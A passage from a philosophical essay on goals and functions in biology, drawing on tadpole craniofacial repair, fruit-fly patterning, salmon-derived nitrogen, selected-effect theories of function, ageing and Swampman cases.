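Frogs can also correct themselves at a later stage. In *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes, which gave African clawed frog tadpoles a wide range of facial defects. They measured the tadpoles' faces over time and found that some of the defects became less severe before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs.

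According to *Bioelectric networks*, when a tadpole's facial organs start in abnormal positions, they take new paths, travel different distances, and still form a normal face. If each organ moved a preset distance, an eye that started 2 millimetres too far back would still be 2 millimetres out of place at the end. The organs' plasticity is good evidence that the tadpole's development protects something about the layout of the face.

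Some defects do not correct themselves. In *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025) compared two drugs that deform the face, thioridazine and ivermectin. They kept embryos in one of the drugs for part of their early development, then moved them to drug-free water. They measured the tadpoles' faces when feeding began and again when the hind legs began to bud, with 24 to 30 animals per group for the eye, mouth and cartilage measurements.

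| Feature | After thioridazine | After ivermectin |
|---|---|---|
| Eye shape | Abnormal at first, later normal | Normal at first, later abnormal |
| Mouth angle | Abnormal at first, later normal | Abnormal at first, later worse |
| Angle of the ceratohyal, a large facial cartilage | Abnormal at first, later normal | Abnormal at first, later worse |
| Width of the cartilage at the front of the lower jaw | Improved, but still abnormal | Worse in every animal |

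The thioridazine results support the idea that the tadpole's development is directed at a normal face. The ivermectin results seem to count against it, but ivermectin may also have damaged whatever the tadpole uses to correct its face. The ivermectin tadpoles had far fewer visible nerves than normal, while the thioridazine tadpoles had extra, disorganised branches. Jones and colleagues suspect that nerves help to start or control the repair, and they plan to test this by changing how the nerves work. If they are right, an ivermectin tadpole is like a torpedo with a cut wire. Without independent evidence of such damage, though, blaming a broken mechanism would be an excuse for ignoring an awkward result.

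The experiment also leaves open how normal the face has to be. Jones and colleagues counted a feature as corrected when it no longer differed significantly from the average in untreated tadpoles. Suppose that a treated group's mouths still differ from normal by 2 degrees on average, and that individual tadpoles in both groups vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. With 25 tadpoles in each group, the standard error of the difference is

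5 × √(2/25) ≈ 1.4 degrees

A difference of 2 degrees is then 1.4 standard errors, which a conventional test would usually not count as significant. With 100 tadpoles in each group, the same difference would be 2.8 standard errors and would be significant. The tadpoles would be just as normal, so their goal can't be described as "no significant difference".

The parts of the face also recover separately. In the thioridazine group, some muscles returned to normal although the cartilage next to them had not fully recovered. The tadpole may be directed at a normal layout for the whole face, or each part may be directed at something more local, with a normal face as the usual result.

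A tadpole's face is temporary, because the animal rebuilds its head when it becomes a frog. By Russell's rule that activity stops at the goal, the normal tadpole face is a goal, since the repair stops there. Someone who thinks the goal is the adult frog can call the tadpole's face a step towards it. An experimenter could test this by checking whether tadpoles with uncorrected faces become normal frogs. If they do, correcting the face was not a necessary step.

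### Gradients and the fly with too much head

McShea and Babcock point out that a cell's genes carry no information about where in the embryo the cell lies. The chemical gradients they count as fields can supply this information, because the concentration of a substance changes across many cells, so cells in different places receive different signals.

A well-known example occurs in the fruit fly. The mother leaves messenger RNA from a gene called *bicoid* at the front end of the egg. The embryo uses it to make a protein, which spreads towards the back and becomes scarcer with distance. At a distance x from the front, its concentration is roughly

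C(x) = C₀ × e^(−x/λ)

C₀ is the concentration at the front, and λ is the distance over which the concentration falls to about 37% of its starting value. In a simplified model, cells form head structures wherever the concentration is above some threshold T. The head region then ends at

x = λ × ln(C₀/T)

If λ is 100 micrometres and C₀ is eight times T, the head region is about 208 micrometres long. Doubling C₀ lengthens it to about 277 micrometres, in an egg about 500 micrometres long. If nothing else corrected the pattern, the fly's head would be much too large.

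Real flies do better than this. *Drosophila Embryonic Pattern Repair* (Namba et al., 1997) studied embryos whose mothers had more or fewer than the usual two copies of *bicoid*. The early pattern was wrong, but the embryos developed into fairly normal larvae and adults. More cells than usual died in regions that were too large, and fewer died in regions that were too small. The repair had limits, since fewer embryos survived when their mothers had six copies.

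The *bicoid* gradient therefore can't be what defines a normal body for the fly, because the body came out nearly right when the gradient was wrong. Perhaps the signals that control which cells die define it. But someone could argue, as with the torpedo's hydrophones, that each cell is directed only at keeping its own signals in balance and that a normal fly is a distant effect of this. We can still use the mechanism to rule out a candidate goal such as fertilising the soil, if no part of the growing fly registers how much nitrogen its remains will add.

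### From adult form to fertiliser

The plant that fertilises the soil is only an illustration, but biologists have raised a similar problem about death. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*), DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) note that multicellular organisms have a persistent and plastic tendency towards death. They think it would be biologically meaningless to call death the organism's goal, and conclude that persistence and plasticity are not enough to give a system a goal.

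This is a good objection to anyone who counts as a goal every outcome that organisms reach by many routes, but it is weaker against someone who asks what an organism's corrections protect. A dog's body has many ways of offsetting threats to its life but, as far as anyone knows, no way of offsetting a vet's cure for pneumonia. The dog will eventually die because its body's repairs will fail.

Pacific salmon are a harder case, because they die within weeks of spawning and their bodies do act as fertiliser. They hatch in fresh water, gain nearly all their weight at sea, and return to their home streams to breed. Bears carry many of them into the forest, and floods leave others on the banks.

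Ecologists estimate how much nitrogen the trees get from salmon by measuring nitrogen-15, a heavy form of nitrogen that is more common in salmon than in most forest soils. They express the amount as a value called δ15N, and calculate

share from salmon = (trees by the stream − trees without salmon) / (salmon − trees without salmon)

For example, if the δ15N values are 1 for trees by the stream, −3 for trees without salmon and 13 for salmon, the share is 4/16, or 25%. James Helfield and Robert Naiman used this method in southeast Alaska in 2001 and estimated that trees and shrubs near spawning streams got about 22–24% of the nitrogen in their leaves from salmon.

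These estimates depend on the comparison trees. Bacteria in wet soil turn some nitrogen into gas and tend to leave the heavy form behind, so trees by a stream can have a high δ15N for reasons unrelated to salmon. If the trees in the example would have had a value of −1 without salmon, the share falls to 2/14, about 14%. Young salmon also carry some nitrogen back to the sea, so the net contribution is smaller than the amount the adults bring in. Helfield and Naiman also reported that spruces grew faster near spawning streams, but Matthew Kirchhoff criticised this finding in a comment published in 2003.

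Thomas Quinn and colleagues later tested the effect on growth directly. For 20 years they threw the sockeye salmon carcasses from a 2-kilometre Alaskan stream onto the same bank, more than 200,000 fish in all. In 2018 they reported that the extra carcasses had increased the growth of the white spruces there.

Their experiment also separates the salmon's life from its use as fertiliser. Salmon whose bodies ended up on the far bank had grown, migrated and spawned like any others, and nothing they did while alive offset the change. But a dead salmon, like an exploded torpedo, can't adjust, so the choices of living fish would be a fairer test. Most salmon return to the stream where they hatched, which they recognise largely by smell, and they don't choose a stream by how much its trees lack nitrogen.

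Russell describes another kind of test, in which the experimenter supplies the outcome. A rabbit that has lost blood makes new red blood cells until it has the normal number. If someone quickly replaces the lost blood by transfusion, the rabbit does not make these extra cells, and it does not destroy the transfused cells, as it would if they had raised its blood count above normal. This is strong evidence that the rabbit's body is directed at a certain number of red blood cells.

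Feeding the soil or the forest fails the same test, so it is a poor candidate for the goal, even though growth promotes it. Fisheries managers have added fertiliser to some streams that have lost most of their salmon, and the salmon that return still spawn and die there. Plants also keep growing in well-manured fields.

### Mules, marsupials and castrated salmon

Reproduction is a much more plausible goal than fertilising a forest, but an animal can develop normally even if it never reproduces. Mules are nearly always sterile, yet they grow into complete adults and heal their wounds. Worker honeybees also develop into working adults, though they seldom lay eggs. These cases weaken the idea that growth is directed at reproduction, since we can explain the corrections that build a mule without mentioning offspring. They do not show that reproduction is never a goal, because an organism can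 have a goal it cannot reach, and a mule embryo presumably cannot detect that it will be sterile.

Survival has the opposite problem, because some animals sacrifice it to reproduce. DiFrisco and Gawne describe the antechinus, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they become anaemic, carry more parasites and bleed internally. They die shortly after the breeding season, while males that researchers keep from mating live longer. If the male's behaviour were directed above all at his own survival, we would expect him to stop when mating began to kill him.

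Salmon make a similar sacrifice. They generally stop eating when they enter fresh water to breed, and use up their bodies swimming upstream and producing eggs or sperm. In 1961 the physiologist O. H. Robertson reported castrating young kokanee, a kind of sockeye that spends its whole life in fresh water. Some lived for years beyond the age at which kokanee normally spawn and die.

Robertson's castrated salmon weaken the case for death as a goal, because they did not die at the usual time by some other means. They also show that "adult form" is ambiguous. It can mean a large, healthy fish, which a castrated salmon can become, or a salmon in breeding condition, with a hooked jaw and spawning colours, in which case reaching the adult form helps kill the fish.

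Some animals do protect their reproduction directly. Russell reports that the northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, commonly lays five to nine eggs. When someone removed an egg each day and left one in the nest, a flicker in Massachusetts laid 71 eggs in 73 days. The bird kept replacing its lost eggs despite the considerable strain on itself. Its goal might still be a full nest rather than surviving chicks. A tester could check this by replacing the missing eggs with wooden ones. If the flicker then stopped laying, its laying would depend on signs of a full nest, much as the T-5's steering depended on signs of a ship.

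### Development and the organism

A growing mule makes corrections that protect its bodily form whether or not it can have offspring, while a flicker replaces lost eggs after its own body is complete. We could say that development and the organism have different goals. Development would be directed at a working body of roughly the normal kind, and the adult's behaviour would be directed at feeding, staying alive or breeding, depending on the time of year.

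Although development is only the organism passing through the stages of its life, the experiments disturb particular processes, so their results are about those processes. A process may therefore have a goal that differs from the organism's. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar point about claims that an organism "as a whole" controls its parts. In mammals, for example, one group of nerve cells largely controls the body's daily rhythm. A researcher can change those cells, the animal's temperature or its behaviour, but can change the whole animal only by changing some of its parts.

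The science writer Philip Ball objects in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that a part can still act for the whole. A brain circuit may trigger an insect's turn, but other organs have to supply information and carry out the movement, and evolution selects whole organisms. This is a reason to relate the circuit's work to the insect's life, but it doesn't show that the insect has one goal, because a whole animal can also have conflicting goals. A male antechinus that eats when hungry and then mates himself to death seems to have such goals.

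### Disguised psychology

Perhaps these goals are only a way of speaking about natural selection. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that describing organisms as agents that pursue their own goals is "cryptically cognitive", meaning that people who do so apply psychological ideas to things without minds while claiming not to. They accept that a bacterium is goal-directed if this only means that it has adaptations produced by natural selection. They also accept that people, and perhaps some other animals with complex nervous systems, represent goals in their minds. But they reject the idea that yeast, ferns and mammals share some further kind of purpose.

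They argue that a goal can explain something only if we can detect it separately from what actually happened, and they doubt that anyone can do this without appealing to natural selection. A person can report what she is trying to do, but a stem cell can't. If the cell becomes a muscle cell, we may say that this was its goal, but if it dies instead, we could equally say that its goal was to die. Similarly, saying that a wound closes because the body has the goal of healing doesn't predict when healing will fail, whereas a detailed account of the signals between cells might.

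Like Okasha, DiFrisco and Gawne point to evidence that people see purpose where there is none. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and most viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions. Other studies suggest that people who have to answer quickly more readily accept false claims about purpose, such as the claim that the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light. DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge that such findings do not prove that it is wrong to treat organisms as agents.

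Driesch's career supports the worry about where talk of goals can lead. In his sea urchin paper, he still expected a broadly mechanistic explanation of development. He later concluded that a non-physical factor, which he called entelechy, guided the embryo. Naming it did not help other biologists decide which chemical to look for or which cell to move.

Ball replies that biologists should explain agency mechanistically, rather than treat it as a rival to mechanisms. Melting, for example, is still real when we explain it by the movements of water molecules. Likewise, he says, hunger is an adaptation, but saying so does not explain how the brain produces it or what a hungry animal will do next. Natural selection helps to explain why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular fox gives up halfway across a field. In Ball's view, evolution gives organisms real goals, and a theory of agency should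 explain how they set priorities among them.

He also points out that biologists routinely describe cells as correcting errors, for example when they copy DNA, and that errors require a standard of success. This is a better reply than the comparison with melting, because ice can't melt incorrectly. But a sceptic can say that a copying "error" is just a kind of mismatch that natural selection has favoured removing. Ball agrees with the sceptics that some writers have claimed too much for agency. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026) is similarly cautious. It treats the claim that living things are goal-directed as uncontroversial, but warns that talk of agency could distract researchers from mechanisms.

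The embryo experiments partly meet the demand for evidence. Researchers can detect what a tadpole would do after a different disturbance, as distinct from what it has actually done. Someone who believed that tadpoles are directed at a normal face could have predicted the recovery from thioridazine without knowing which genes or nerves were involved. The same person would have been wrong about ivermectin, and would have needed to study the mechanism to find out why. So the goal helps predict some outcomes, even without assuming that tadpoles have minds, but it does not replace the mechanism.

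Neither side of this dispute gives a way to pick a single goal. DiFrisco and Gawne suggest that an organism's "goals" are outcomes that increase its inclusive fitness (roughly, its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives), such as finding a mate or fighting off an infection. For a young salmon, a normal jaw, a full stomach, a safe journey to the sea and successful spawning all fit that description.

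## Using selection history to choose among biological effects

We may be able to choose among the many outcomes that help a salmon pass on its genes by looking at its ancestors. If some effects of its ancestors' growth explain why salmon grow as they do now, we could say that a salmon grows for the sake of those effects and not for others, such as feeding the trees.

### Wright's formula

Larry Wright's account of what a part is for has a counterpart for behaviour. As Koons puts it in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, a behaviour B occurs for the sake of an outcome G if

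1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

A plant's regrowth after hail tends to bring about its adult form, its seeds and the nutrients it leaves in the soil. Only the word "because" gives a basis for choosing among these effects.

Through natural selection, an organism can do something because of the effects that doing it had in the past. Suppose that in a meadow with frequent hail, plants that regrow their leaves have 20% more surviving offspring than other plants, and their offspring inherit the tendency. If 1% of the plants regrow their leaves at the start, about 99% will do so after 50 generations. A plant that regrows its leaves today therefore does so partly because regrowth led to more offspring in earlier generations.

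A selected effect is an effect that explains in this way why a trait spread or why a species kept it. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, reject the theory that functions are selected effects, but acknowledge it as the most widely accepted of the theories that define function by a trait's causal history.

Some effects accompany selection without explaining it. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes Elliott Sober's example of a toy cylinder full of balls. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which happen to be red, fall through all the holes to the bottom. Sober says there is selection *of* red balls but selection *for* small ones, because a small blue ball would have reached the bottom and a large red one would not.

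Like being red, releasing nutrients is normally not the trait selected for. An ancestor would have had just as many offspring if a flood had washed its remains out to sea, but none if it had enriched the soil without setting seed. Selection for regrowth spread plants that leave more nutrients behind, but the nutrients don't explain why those plants spread.

Wright's formula needs something like selection to exclude cases such as one Koons describes, in which ice in a rock crevice holds the crevice open. The ice is there partly because it holds the crevice open, so the formula implies that the ice is there to hold it open. Ruth Millikan's definition of a "proper function" requires, in the central case, that a thing with the function F be a copy of earlier things that did F, and that it exist because they did F. The ice doesn't meet this definition because it isn't a copy of earlier ice.

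Selection history also supplies the standard that the torpedo with crossed wires lacked. A diseased kidney that holds the blood at a deadly concentration is malfunctioning, because kidneys spread by keeping it at a safe level. Similarly, a sterile mule can have organs for reproduction, because those organs helped its horse and donkey ancestors breed.

### When feeding the soil would count

Nutrients could become a selected effect if they helped a plant's own descendants. Suppose a variant of the plant grows leaves that rot faster. Growing them costs it one surviving seedling, but the extra nutrients allow ten more seedlings nearby to survive. If a fraction f of those ten are its own offspring, then, ignoring other relatives, selection favours the variant when

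10 × f > 1

or when more than one in ten of the extra seedlings are its own. If the wind scatters seeds over a whole valley, the fraction might be one in a hundred, so the plant would gain a tenth of a seedling and lose a whole one. If the seeds drop at the plant's foot, the fraction might be six in ten and the plant would gain six, although seedlings that close together would also compete with each other.

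Even if faster-rotting leaves had no drawbacks, they would need to give plants more than a tiny advantage to spread by selection. In a population of N breeding plants, chance largely outweighs any proportional advantage well below 1/(2N). For 1,000 plants, that threshold is one in 2,000, so an advantage of one in 10,000 would hardly affect which plants spread.

In some *Stegodyphus* spiders, the mother's tissues break down while she is still alive, and her young eat her. Her body feeds few young besides her own, so feeding them is very plausibly a selected effect. A dead salmon feeds other salmon's young, as well as bears and trees, so the case for a selected effect is much weaker.

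Even if nutrients did help a plant's seedlings enough to matter, this would only add feeding those seedlings to the list of selected effects, alongside setting seed. It would not add enriching the soil in general.

### Neander's antelope

Selection history therefore rules out some candidate goals but leaves several that lie on one causal chain. In "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995), the philosopher Karen Neander imagined antelopes with a change in their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The change lets their blood take up more oxygen, so they can live higher in the mountains, which helps them survive and reproduce.

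Something similar has happened in the Tibetan antelope, which lives at 3,600 to 5,500 metres. Signore and Storz (2020), in *Biochemical pedomorphosis and genetic assimilation in the hypoxia adaptation of Tibetan antelope*, found that adults keep a juvenile form of haemoglobin, which binds oxygen more tightly than the adult form it has replaced.

Neander's antelopes could be said to have their haemoglobin for taking up oxygen, for living at altitude or for reproducing. Sober's distinction doesn't exclude any of these, because each explains why the change in haemoglobin spread. The change gave the antelopes the extra oxygen they needed to live higher up, and living higher up helped them to reproduce. If it hadn't, the extra oxygen would have made no difference to selection.

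Okasha gives a general reason to expect this. If a behaviour produces a later effect only by producing an earlier one, and the later effect raises fitness, then the earlier one must raise it too. So if the plant's regrowth spread because it led to seeds, it also spread because it led to more leaf, more captured sunlight and a full-sized stem.

### Dretske's bacteria

Haemoglobin's effects at least happen one after another, but in an example from Fred Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986), the candidate effects are different descriptions of a single movement. Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field, and those in the northern hemisphere swim along it towards magnetic north. The field there also points downwards, so they swim away from the surface, where the oxygen would harm them. Where the field slopes at 70 degrees below the horizontal,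 a bacterium that swims 10 centimetres along it moves 3.4 centimetres north and 9.4 centimetres down.

The bacterium's goal could be to follow the magnetic field north or to reach water with little oxygen. Following the field is the more specific description, since a bacterium could also reach such water by sinking or by following a chemical trail. Its ancestors survived because they followed the field, and this helped them because it led to low-oxygen water, where they were safer. The history of selection therefore fits both descriptions.

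If an experimenter holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacterium follows the magnet's field up to the surface and dies. Whether it succeeded depends on whether its goal was to follow the field or to find safe water. The T-5 and its noisemaker posed the same puzzle. The bacterium's evolutionary history doesn't solve it, because its ancestors hardly ever met a bar magnet, and cases that separate the two goals were too rare to affect which ancestors survived.

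Dretske thought the matter was unsettled for such a simple creature, so he looked for more definite cases among animals that can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ways to detect it.

### Preferring the most specific effect

Neander thought biologists could improve on this by taking a part's function to be the most specific thing that selection favoured it for doing. On her proposal, the haemoglobin's function is to increase oxygen uptake, which helps produce the later effects.

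This fits how a vet would look for a fault. If a wolf breaks an antelope's leg and the antelope dies on the mountainside, the antelope has failed to survive at altitude, but nothing is wrong with its haemoglobin. If the haemoglobin's function were to keep antelopes alive in the mountains, we would have to say that the haemoglobin had failed too.

The preference for more specific effects may favour binding oxygen tightly over increasing its uptake. Haemoglobin itself only binds oxygen, and the blood takes up more of it only if the lungs bring in air, so tight binding is more specific to the haemoglobin. Neander can insist that a function must be useful. Tight binding isn't useful in itself, because it can also make the oxygen harder to release to the muscles, but uptake isn't useful in itself either.

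The same preference suggests that the bacterium's magnets are for following the magnetic field, so the magnets are working properly even when the bacterium follows a bar magnet to its death. This is a reasonable account of the magnets' function, but it is less satisfying as an account of the bacterium's goal.

Garson's rule in *Ageing and the Goal of Evolution* explains the difference. He says that, at least in biology, goals belong to wholes and functions to parts. A mouse can have the goal of getting a scrap of food, but that isn't its function, while its feet have the function of moving it about. When ecologists say that mountain lions have the function of regulating the deer population, Garson points out, they are treating the lions as parts of an ecosystem. If he is right, we could use Neander's proposal to work out exactly what haemoglobin is for and still not know the antelope's goal.

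### Flies, food and fitness

Philosophers of mind have argued about this problem for decades, because many of them hope to explain what a mental state is about by what selection favoured it for doing. Their usual example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past. It will catch a pellet, but in the places where frogs evolved, such things were usually flies. (Frogs eat other things too, as Artiga acknowledges, but philosophers generally ignore this.)

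One popular argument applies Sober's comparison to the frog. If small dark things had usually been pellets, frogs wouldn't have evolved to catch them. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to catch red triangles. So the frog's visual system is for detecting flies rather than small dark things.

According to Artiga, philosophers who use this kind of argument to pick out a single target reach different answers. Kim Sterelny concluded that the frog detects flies. Millikan and Lawrence Shapiro concluded that it detects food, because frogs would have ignored flies that weren't food. Carolyn Price, in *Functions in Mind* (2001), arrived at something like nutritious flies.

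Price officially rejects the argument, but Artiga thinks she relies on it when she explains her own abstractness condition on functions. The idea is to leave out details that made no difference to selection. For example, if a different change to the antelope's haemoglobin had increased oxygen uptake just as much, it would have spread just as well, so we should describe the function as increasing oxygen uptake, without mentioning the particular change.

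This is a sensible way to remove unnecessary detail, but it is hard to know when to stop. Antelopes that got more oxygen in some other way, perhaps from larger lungs, would have done as well in the mountains, and antelopes that found equally good grazing in the valley wouldn't have needed the mountains. The philosophers Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths (1995) extended the argument about frogs as far as it would go. If flies had not increased the frogs' fitness, selection would have favoured catching something else that did. By this reasoning, frogs must be detecting "fitness-enhancing things", and so must every other animal that detects anything. An abstractness condition needs a further rule to prevent this, and that rule, rather than the condition itself, then determines the choice between oxygen, altitude and offspring.

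Artiga also argues that the frog argument isn't Sober's comparison, because it changes something that Sober's comparison holds fixed. In the toy, the holes stay the same size while we imagine different balls. To imagine frogs that catch red triangles, we have to change the frogs' eyes as well as the flies, so we learn what would have been useful to a different frog.

### Answers at different levels

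Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to treat the descriptions as alternatives. Their example was a polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. Selection was for warmth and not for weight, because a warm, light coat would still have spread and a heavy coat that let the cold in would not. But it would be silly to ask whether selection was for warmth or for fitness, because the coat increased the bear's fitness by keeping it warm.

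They therefore accepted several descriptions of what the frog detects. A neuroanatomist can say that it detects small dark moving things, an ecologist that it detects flies, and a population geneticist that it detects things that increase its fitness. They called what remains "a genuine indeterminacy but a harmless one".

Artiga objects to their comparison between levels. A red ball has to be coloured, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that sorts balls by their redness selects them for being red or for being coloured. But a warm coat doesn't have to increase fitness, and in a hot country it wouldn't. Something can also be a fly without being food, so we can compare the two descriptions. This is a good reply to the claim that the comparison makes no sense, but it does less to show that only one of the descriptions is right, because the frog's ancestors benefited both by catching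 flies and by getting food.

He also complains that if the answer depends on what a biologist wants to explain, it is no longer a fact about the frog. Goode and Griffiths could reply that all the facts are in the frog's history, and that the biologist's interests only determine which of them she mentions.

The bar magnet is a harder test of whether the indeterminacy is harmless. The bacterium has succeeded at one level and failed at another. These results don't contradict each other, and a biologist can continue her work if she says which level she means. But someone who wanted to know whether the bacterium had reached its goal still has two answers.

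### Reproduction as the overall goal

One could instead choose the last effect in the chain. Taking up oxygen and living at altitude both helped the antelopes because they led to more descendants, so perhaps reproduction is the antelope's overall goal and the others are steps towards it. Okasha reports that evolutionary biologists often treat survival and reproduction, or the maximisation of fitness, as an organism's overall goal, and finding food, attracting mates and raising young as intermediate goals.

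He means this talk metaphorically. When a worker honeybee eats another worker's eggs, her "goal" of having the queen's offspring take their place is the evolutionary function of her behaviour, not what motivates her. But he thinks the metaphor captures something real, which he calls unity of purpose. Most of an organism's traits evolved because they contributed to the same thing, and treating the organism as if it had a single goal highlights this.

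The metaphor is misleading where the unity breaks down. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a form of the X chromosome that destroys all the sperm carrying a Y, so they produce far fewer usable sperm than other males. The trait spread because it benefits that X chromosome, which all the remaining sperm carry, even though it doesn't benefit the male.

Okasha's other example is an ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum*. Every evening the ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps itself there with its jaws, which makes a sheep more likely to swallow them both. Unlike the ant's foraging, this climbing serves the fluke's reproduction rather than the ant's. If selection history determines what the climbing is for, we can't infer the goal of a behaviour from the history of the animal that performs it.

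Such conflicts are exceptions, since organisms have evolved ways of suppressing them. The larger difficulty is that if fitness is the goal, nearly every organism has the same goal. Fitness therefore can't explain why an oak grows towards the light while a bacterium swims away from the surface. To explain that, we need the intermediate goals, and we again have to choose among them.

### Weismann on ageing

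A plant that has set seed, or an animal that has finished breeding, seems to have reached this overall goal, so one might expect nothing it does afterwards to matter. August Weismann made a similar claim in his 1881 lecture "The Duration of Life", one of the first serious evolutionary discussions of ageing. He called maturity and reproduction the aim and purpose of life, though he explained that this was a figure of speech. As Garson recounts, Weismann held that an individual that has produced enough offspring to replace those that die is of no more value to the species and "has fulfilled its duty and may die". He made an exception for species that care for their young.

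Later biologists dropped his appeal to the good of the species but kept part of his account. Peter Medawar wrote that a genetic disaster that struck a mouse on the day it weaned its last litter would have no evolutionary consequences.

Garson thinks the picture misrepresents why organisms age. Natural selection does remove harmful mutations more slowly when the harm comes late in life, but the standard explanation is that few individuals live long enough to suffer it. Imagine an animal that breeds equally well in every year of its life and has a 90% chance of surviving each year. The share of its expected offspring that it would produce after age x is

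0.9^x

A mutation that killed the animal at 20 would reduce its expected offspring by about 12%, and one that killed it at 40 would reduce them by about 1.5%. Selection acts much more weakly against the later-acting mutation, even though the animal has no age at which it stops reproducing. W. D. Hamilton argued in 1966 that selection would weaken with age even if fertility rose. Garson acknowledges that some researchers give more weight to the smaller number of old individuals in a population than to accidental deaths, but their explanation doesn't require Weismann's idea of a completed reproductive duty either.

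An individual can also affect selection after it stops breeding. In some human societies, children do better when their grandmothers help to raise them, and the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues have suggested that selection shaped menopause for this reason. A honeybee's sting benefits her sisters' offspring rather than her own. So if there is an overall goal, it has to be inclusive fitness and not just having offspring.

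Weismann's claim also makes it easy to confuse what selection favours with what it fails to prevent. When an annual plant moves nitrogen from its leaves to its seeds, the leaves die, and soon the plant does too. Selection may have favoured the move because it made better seeds, in which case the death that follows would be a side effect rather than the function of the process.

### A plant without ancestors

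All of this depends on the organism having a history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact physical copy of a man. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the intuition that the copy would have thoughts like anyone else's. This intuition is a problem for philosophers such as Millikan, Dretske and Neander, who base the content of thoughts on selection.

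A swamp plant raises the same problem without involving thoughts. Like the torpedo that a flood assembled in a scrapyard, it owes its structure to chance. It grows, and when hail tears its leaves, it grows new ones. On a selected-effects account, this regrowth isn't for anything, although the plant beside it, identical down to the last molecule, regrows its leaves for the sake of setting seed.

Defenders of selected effects can reply that they are explaining what functions are in the actual world, where such plants don't occur. Similarly, an imaginary liquid that looks like water doesn't refute a chemist who says that water is H₂O. This is a fair answer to the lightning example, but Koons points out that Millikan's account gives a similar result in a case that must have occurred many times. The first animal to have a useful new trait has no ancestors that benefited from it. The first of Neander's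 antelopes with the altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen and may have lived longer for it, but on this account taking up more oxygen was not yet a function of its haemoglobin.

Koons finds it equally odd that the sightless eyes of cave fish should still have the function of seeing. A common definition, used in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, avoids this problem by counting only recent selection, so an eye loses its function once selection has stopped maintaining it for long enough. The definition doesn't solve the problem of the first antelope, which has no past selection of the right kind at all.

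John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter (1987) argued instead that a trait has a function if it tends to help its bearer survive, whatever happened to the bearer's ancestors, so the first antelope's haemoglobin and the swamp plant's regrowth both have functions. On the organisational accounts that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the whole system, which in turn maintains the part. The swamp plant's new leaves make sugar for its roots, and the roots supply the leaves with water, so the leaves have a function from the first day. Its seeds are harder to explain this way because they do nothing to keep the plant alive.

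## Using the organism's good to choose its goal

Perhaps an organism's goals are the effects of its behaviour that are good for it. A swamp plant's new leaves would then count as a goal, because they benefit the plant from the first day and it would starve without them, but the nutrients released by its remains would not, because the plant is dead by then. This would also explain why a kidney that slowly poisons its owner is malfunctioning.

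### Bedau's value condition

Bedau thinks his pendulums have no goals because their behaviour needn't benefit anyone. He tests this idea by making the marble in the bowl useful without changing how it moves. In one version, an animal has a marble and bowl in its body as an organ of balance. In another, people put the bowl on a surface and watch the marble to find out how stable the surface is. In both versions the marble belongs to a system with a goal, and Bedau concludes that the benefit is at least part of what was missing.

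The animal and the people also make the system more complex, so complexity might be what matters. Bedau replies that a solar system full of moons, rings and comets could contain a simple system like the marble's, and neither would need to have a goal. This is a good reply to someone who thinks complexity is enough, but it is weaker against someone who thinks feedback is what matters, because the animal uses the marble to correct its posture, while a solar system doesn't use its parts to correct anything.

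In Bedau's sense, something can be "good for" a thing only if that thing can be better or worse off. Water is good for a plant because the plant has interests of its own, such as surviving and flourishing, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Water running into a bath sustains the whirlpool over the plughole but isn't good for it, because the whirlpool has no interests. Bedau acknowledges that explaining why plants have interests and whirlpools don't would require a theory of value.

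He offers value only as a necessary condition, so it can rule out a candidate goal, but several candidates may meet it. He adds in a note that the outcome needn't actually be valuable if a suitable person believed or intended it to be. A torpedo can therefore have a goal even if sinking the destroyer does the navy no good.

### Spawning and feeding the trees

Whether Bedau's condition selects reproduction over releasing fertiliser depends on who has to benefit. His examples of goal-directed systems include a steam engine with a governor, which benefits its users, so the beneficiary evidently need not be the system itself. Who has to benefit matters in the case of the Pacific salmon.

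| Effect of the salmon's life | Good for the salmon? | Good for anything else? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing large at sea | Yes | Yes, for the bears that later eat it |
| Spawning | Apparently not, since it uses up the salmon's body | Perhaps, for its young |
| Fertilising the trees | No, since the salmon is dead | Yes, for the trees |

If a goal only has to benefit something, feeding the trees qualifies. Spawning may even have a weaker claim, because the trees already exist, whereas philosophers disagree about whether bringing something into existence can benefit it. Requiring that the salmon itself benefit rules out feeding the trees, but it also rules out spawning.

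Bedau could answer that reproducing is part of a salmon's good even though it kills the salmon. His definition allows this, because something can be good for an organism either by promoting its interests or by being part of them. A novelist, for example, may be better off for finishing a book that ruined her health. But she cared about the book, so the comparison may not extend to a plant, which doesn't care about its seeds.

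Gardeners cut the dead flowers off sweet peas before seeds form, which keeps the plants flowering for longer. This is good for the sweet peas if a plant's good is to stay alive and vigorous, but bad for them if its good is to leave offspring. We could call either one "flourishing", so the word doesn't help us decide which is the plant's good.

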